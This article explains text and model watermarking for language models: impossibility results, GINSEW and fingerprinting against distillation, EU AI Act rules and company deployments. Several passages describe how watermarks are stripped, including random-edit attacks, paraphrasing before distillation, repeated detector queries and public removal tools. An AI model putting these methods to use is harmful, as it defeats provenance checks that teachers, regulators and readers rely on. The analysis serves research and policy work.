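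Wang told students at UC San Diego in 2025 that this method "in some sense" combines the robustness of the Unigram watermark with undetectability. The qualification is needed because Christ and Gunn's guarantee covers random substitutions and deletions, while the Unigram theorem also covers edits by an opponent who knows the list and picks the most damaging ones. In Bangkok, Wang had described progress towards an undetectable Unigram watermark as "still a bit far from practical". A pseudorandom code tolerates small changes, so it too would leave the watermark in place when someone changes "safe" to "unsafe".

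### Is a strong watermark impossible?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text much worse. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. They proved that, under two assumptions, no watermarking method can be strong, even if the attacker doesn't know the key. The guarantees for the Unigram watermark and for pseudorandom codes are of the weak kind, so the theorem does not contradict them.

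The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A manageable number of these changes must also be able to turn any good answer into practically any other.

In the proof, an attacker keeps making such changes and undoes any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the text is practically a random draw from all the good answers, unconnected to the original. A watermark with a low false positive rate can mark only a small share of those answers, so the result is very probably unmarked. The meaning may change completely along the way, but a student hiding an essay's origin only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

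Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on news text from Llama2-7B. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the originals only slightly, but the reported comparison covers only texts on which the attack succeeded.

The second assumption fails when good answers are rare and far apart. A request for a long palindrome may have many good answers, but replacing a word in one of them nearly always spoils it. The attacker then cannot edit the watermark away, and may not be able to write another palindrome unaided. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where a prompt has only one good answer, such as a calculation in a fixed format, nobody can watermark that answer. They also argue that stronger models will favour the attacker, who could add arbitrary conditions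 to a prompt until the model has no choices left for hiding a signal. The models of 2023 could not yet follow such conditions.

The objection is sound but covers a fairly narrow range of prompts. If the false positive rate is 3 in 100,000, a prompt must have about 33,000 good answers for even one, on average, to carry the watermark. The objection therefore applies only to prompts with tens of thousands of good answers or more and no path of small changes between them. Prompts for student essays and news articles do not obviously fit that description.

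In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) suspect that even stories may form separate "islands". Getting from *Star Wars* to *The Lord of the Rings* in small steps would mean passing through muddled mixtures of the two. They tested both assumptions on texts from Llama-3.1-70B with three watermarks. After up to 1,000 rounds of changes, they asked language models which of two starting texts an altered text had come from. The models eventually answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the texts were far from random draws. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human verdicts.

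The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average. The figure fell to about 10% after human reviewers rejected the texts that had become worse.

This is good evidence that the assumptions did not hold for attacks in 2025, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin, so the perfect score in the first test does not rule out removal. The averages also include methods that rarely worked, which a sensible attacker would avoid. The most successful combination of watermark and attack had a removal rate of 75%, or 49% after review, though the reviewers saw only 20 of those texts. Harel-Canada and colleagues concede that better automatic judges could make the attacks viable.

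Zhang and colleagues think a weak watermark will not stop a determined attacker but can still keep generated text out of training data and make cheating less convenient.

### Watermarks for models

Li's part of the tutorial dealt with copied models. In distillation, someone asks a company's model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This can be cheap. Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, mention a Stanford group that reported imitating ChatGPT with $600 worth of queries. Their method, GINSEW, is meant to leave a trace of distillation in the copy, though it does not prevent the copying.

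GINSEW randomly divides the vocabulary into two groups of equal size. For each input, a hash with a secret key produces a number g between 0 and 1. The program then changes Q, the total probability of the first group, as follows:

new Q = (Q + ε(1 + cos(f·g))) / (1 + 2ε)

Here f is a secret frequency and ε is the strength of the watermark. The second group gets the rest of the probability, and the tokens within each group keep their relative chances. With ε at 0.2, as in the main experiments, a Q of 0.5 changes to a value between 0.36 and 0.64, depending on the input. Plotted against g for many inputs, the new values of Q form a wave.

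A model that learns from enough of these answers learns the wave too. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it many inputs and records the probability of the first group each time. The owner then computes a periodogram, which measures how strongly the data oscillate at each frequency. A clear peak at the secret frequency indicates that the suspect learned from the watermarked model. In one example, a distilled model's peak was more than 20 times as strong as the background, while an independent model had no peak.

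For the main test, Zhao, Wang and Li distilled 20 models by training them on a watermarked model's answers, and trained 30 others independently on the original data. They repeated this for two German-to-English translation datasets and for a task of writing short-story endings. In all three cases, every distilled model had a stronger signal than every independent one, giving a mean average precision of 100. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score to between 87 and 93, compared with 60 to 69 for two older methods that hide their signal in the choice of synonyms. The watermark reduced quality only slightly. On one translation dataset, for example, the score for agreement with reference translations fell from 34.6 to 34.2.

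The paper reports a false positive rate of zero based on the perfect scores, but that is true only of the 30 models in each test. With no false alarms among 30, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Detection also became unreliable when the distilled model was much smaller. One small design scored 54 on story endings, compared with about 44 for a random order. The signal remained clear when half of the training data was watermarked but was weak when only a small portion was. The test also needs many inputs and works best with access to the suspect model's probabilities, although a trial with the text alone found a weaker peak.

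### Fingerprints and inherited watermarks

A company that publishes its model has a different problem, because others can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that the publisher train the model before release to respond to a secret prompt with a particular text. If a suspect model gives the same response, it probably descends from the original. In tests on 11 models, the trained response persisted through fine-tuning.

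The Bangkok slides in *Watermarking for Large Language Models* compare two ways of implanting a watermark in a model. Training all of the model's weights lets the owner check a suspect model with ordinary queries, but tends to harm performance. Training a small added component, called an adapter, did not harm performance, but the owner then needs access to the suspect model's weights. *EditMF* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids training by inserting invented facts into the model, such as the protagonist of a novel that doesn't exist. The resulting fingerprint was far more robust than one made with LoRA, a common kind of adapter, and nearly as robust as one made by full training.

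A secret prompt is unlikely to expose distillation, because the copier asks ordinary questions and the new model is never trained on the prompt or its secret response. Li also presented DeepJudge, which needs no watermark and applies to distillation as well as fine-tuning. It compares two models' behaviour on several measures and takes a majority vote. But similar behaviour is less direct evidence of copying than a secret response that an independent model would be unlikely to give.

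Ordinary text watermarks can also reveal distillation, because a model trained on watermarked text may inherit the pattern. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a copier could get the benefit of distillation without the watermark. Two methods removed the inherited watermark thoroughly across several pairs of models and several watermarks: paraphrasing the training texts in a targeted way before distillation, and neutralising the watermark as the new model generated text. The second also preserved what the new model had learned and needed little extra computation. An inherited watermark can therefore expose a copier who doesn't remove it, but its absence is not evidence that a model was developed independently.

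## How has text watermarking entered AI law and products?

The tutorial's surviving slides contain very little about policy beyond the White House commitments and a pointer to the survey *SoK*, whose policy section describes the law around the time of the tutorial. There, Zhao and colleagues found the legal texts vague and urged lawmakers to match their demands to what watermarks can do.

### The American measures

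The survey's main federal example is Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which gave government agencies 240 days to report on ways to detect and label synthetic content, including watermarks. It did not require companies to mark anything, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The survey also lists four bills in Congress, none of which passed before that Congress ended the same month.

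California's AB 3211 would have added requirements for tracking where content came from, but the bill failed in the State Senate. Another bill, SB 942, became law and took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative models to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a tool that detects it. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggests that Anthropic's new text watermark may serve to comply with both SB 942 and EU law. That seems unlikely for SB 942, which does not cover text.

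### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing.

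The Act mentions watermarks as one possible technique but does not require them. Six independent experts supplied the details in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the European Commission published on 10 June. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Commission, signatories can use the Code's measures to show that they comply, while other companies must prove to the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

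On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including most of the best-known Western developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish open models, were not on the list, but the Act still binds them if they offer their systems in the EU.

### What the Code requires for text

Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text (text outside any file format, such as a chatbot's answer) longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt shorter text because current techniques need about 200 tokens to mark text with even basic reliability. They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

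A fixed length is a crude rule, because detection also depends on how predictable the text is (its entropy). The Code covers predictable text but allows for the possibility that the watermark may be less reliable there. It requires signatories to measure accuracy on texts of different lengths and kinds.

Under the Code, marking and detection should withstand word substitution, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing followed by scanning, but only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. Without that limit, the requirement would rule out every watermark in the tutorial, since paraphrasing often defeated even the Unigram watermark. Signatories must also assess deliberate attempts to remove or copy the mark.

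It also requires low error rates but doesn't set a figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may test their detectors against internal ones. This is a serious gap, because nobody can interpret a positive result without knowing the detector's false positive rate.

The Code lists two of the remedies that Zhao rejected in the tutorial, logs of a model's output and classifiers, as optional measures. Neither is enough to comply on its own. Bontcheva and colleagues consider classifiers, which they call forensic detection, too immature. That judgment is harsh on the best commercial products, though they do miss a lot of disguised machine text.

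Each company has its own key, so someone with a suspect text may have to try one detector after another. Signatories must make this easier by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard way of sending queries to the right detectors, build a shared detector, mark the content with a publicly readable "signpost" that identifies the detector to use, or choose another equally effective solution.

Trying every detector raises the risk of a false alarm, just as trying several green lists does. With ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, the risk is 9.6%. A signal identifying the right detector would avoid most of these tests, but plain text has little room for a second signal alongside the watermark.

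### Signed metadata in files

Images, recordings and documents can carry metadata, so the Code normally requires them to have both a watermark and digitally signed metadata. The same rule covers text inside a PDF or Word file. The usual standard for the metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to Zhao and colleagues, the coalition grew out of two projects whose founders included Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and the *New York Times*.

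Under C2PA, the software that makes or edits a file attaches a note about the file's origin and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the note. The check doesn't depend on entropy or a statistical threshold, so it works as well for a small file as for a large one.

However, a screenshot or a change of format can remove the note, and copying the text out of a document leaves it behind. A text watermark stays in the text when it is copied, but its detector can give only a probability.

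### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google was watermarking Gemini's answers with SynthID-Text by October 2024, well before any EU deadline, and released a public implementation that other developers can use. It signed the Code on 24 July 2026 but, PPC Land reported, warned that adding regulation while the technology was still evolving "could contradict Europe's goals for competitiveness and simplification".

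Anthropic described its own version of SynthID-Text on 14 August 2026, in *How Claude's text watermark works*. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user or the conversation. Anthropic said it applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the temperature or other sampling settings.

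Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark works poorly on short passages and that factual passages and code carry less of it. Code has to be exact in many places, although its comments can be worded more freely.

Proofreading also leaves little trace, because the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses. The Green-Red formula can give a rough estimate. Suppose Claude corrects 30 tokens in a 1,000-token human essay, and all 30 replacements are green. If half the vocabulary is green, the expected number of green tokens rises from 500 to 515 and z is 0.95, below the threshold of 4. Claude would have to replace about 127 tokens, or one in eight, to reach the threshold, even if every replacement were green.

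A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, who owns it, or who is responsible for it. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press offices could watermark their own releases by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. Of these, translation is the most likely to produce a detectable mark.

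A negative result, as with any watermark, doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

OpenAI had a text watermark long before the EU required one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, Aaronson worked on the Gumbel watermark there with Hendrik Kirchner. OpenAI held back from releasing a text watermark. In August 2024 it explained on its website that its method was highly accurate but easy to defeat by having another model reword the text. It also worried that a watermark might stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

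OpenAI committed to watermarking text by signing the Code. It has also adopted Google's SynthID, but Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) mentions this only for images. Neither step shows that ChatGPT's text carried a watermark when the transition period ended on 2 December.

### Does marking make the writing worse?

After Anthropic's announcement, many angry customers cancelled their subscriptions and complained on social media, according to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*. The technology writer John Gruber argued against marking text in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026).

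Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a language model should always choose the best word it can find within the limits of time and cost. For example, "He leaped at the chance" is close to "He jumped at the opportunity", but a careful writer would prefer one or the other. If a secret key influences the choice, the model must sometimes use a worse word for a purpose that doesn't benefit the user. Google's example was a sentence about favourite tropical fruits, in which "bananas" is more probable than "airplanes". Gruber replies that the real choice is between "bananas" and "pineapple", and that readers notice which one they get.

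Models draw their words at random even without a watermark, which the argument leaves out. In the tutorial's Vancouver example, an ordinary model at a temperature of 1 picks a word other than "beaches", its most likely word, 48% of the time. With SynthID-Text, the figure is the same when averaged over keys. For any one key and context, the watermark does favour some words, as Gruber says, but an ordinary random number generator takes no more account of meaning than the watermark does. An operator who always wants the most likely word can turn off the random draws, but that also leaves nowhere to put a watermark.

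Gruber has a better case against the evidence that Google and Anthropic cite. Google compared users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both slightly in favour of the watermark and neither statistically significant. Gruber objects on Daring Fireball that nobody clicks thumbs-down because an answer mentioned bananas instead of pineapple. The objection is fair, and ratings of single answers also can't show whether the watermark makes repeated answers too similar. But raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality, and Gruber offers no measurements showing harm.

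The Code gives Gruber's concern little weight. Bontcheva and colleagues define a watermark as imperceptible to people, but none of the four requirements companies must test covers writing quality. A company that strengthens its watermark to make it more robust could therefore make the text worse without failing any of those tests.

Gruber also argues that companies would have to forbid their users from rephrasing a model's answers, because the watermark is in the word choices. The final Code does not require this. It requires signatories to prohibit people from deliberately removing metadata, which free-form text does not have.

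### Do unmarked models defeat the purpose?

Wang returned to the problem of open models when teaching watermarking at UC San Diego in 2025. People can run these models without a watermark or use them to paraphrase watermarked text. James Padolsey, a developer quoted by Daring Fireball, concludes that the watermark will direct suspicion at ordinary users and do least against deliberate deception. Padolsey's web app, Declaude, rewrites text to remove the typical style of AI prose, which would also remove the watermark. According to CREATe, another developer, Guillaume Meyer, has released a tool to strip the watermark from Claude's text.

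The Code does little to prevent this. Signatories may not offer or promote tools for circumventing the marks, but this rule does not bind other developers. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model and offers it in the EU must mark the output, but this duty does not cover people who run the model themselves. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, listed open models among four areas where the second draft needed strengthening.

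Zhao and colleagues reply that even a fragile watermark is useful, because most people probably won't try to remove it. The argument is most convincing when people lose nothing if their generated text is detected, as when a developer filters such text out of training data.

The argument is less convincing for student essays, because students who cheat have a reason to switch to an unmarked model. If 30% of a class's generated essays came from unmarked models, even a perfect watermark detector would catch no more than 70%, and students could lower that share by telling each other which models are unmarked. The detector would also flag essays by students who had openly used Claude to translate their work. A positive result could still be useful to a university, but it would have to ask how the student had used the model.

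### Who may run the test?

Under the Code, the public can generally check for free any content it may be exposed to. But for free-form text, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational institutions, because text watermarks are less reliable and might mislead people.

Anthropic has used this exception. In an August post, it told readers that the watermark "allows you to" check whether Claude had probably generated a text. Daring Fireball objected that only the key holder could do so. By December, Anthropic was offering the detector in a private preview to the kinds of organisation the Code lists and to selected companies that must check their own output. It planned to widen access over time. Anyone can already use its free checker for signed files.

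The restriction puts people accused of using AI at a disadvantage. A university can apply for access, but individual students do not qualify, so they cannot test an essay before handing it in or repeat a test that went against them. The Code gives them some protection by requiring the detector to issue, on request, a digitally signed record of the result, with a timestamp and a code computed from the text. A student could use this record to confirm which text the university tested and what the result was, but not whether the result was correct. The company must also delete the submitted text immediately after the test.

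Zhao and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes use a detector to design better ways of removing a watermark, which is a reason to limit access to it. In the simplest case, attackers edit a text, test it and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The Code encourages limits on the number of queries, which would slow them down. In thezvi's account of Aaronson's method, the company provides a service that lets anyone check for the watermark.

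A second, public test could meet part of the need. Zhao and colleagues describe watermarks with separate procedures for detection and attribution. Detection tolerates edits and may need a secret key. Attribution uses a digital signature to confirm that a model produced the exact text, and the company can publish the key for checking the signature without helping forgers. The public could then verify a verbatim quotation from a chatbot, but changing a single word would make the test fail, so it would rarely help with an edited essay.

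Bontcheva and colleagues intend the restriction on text detectors to be temporary. It must end once more reliable and robust detectors become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date and does not define how reliable they must be.
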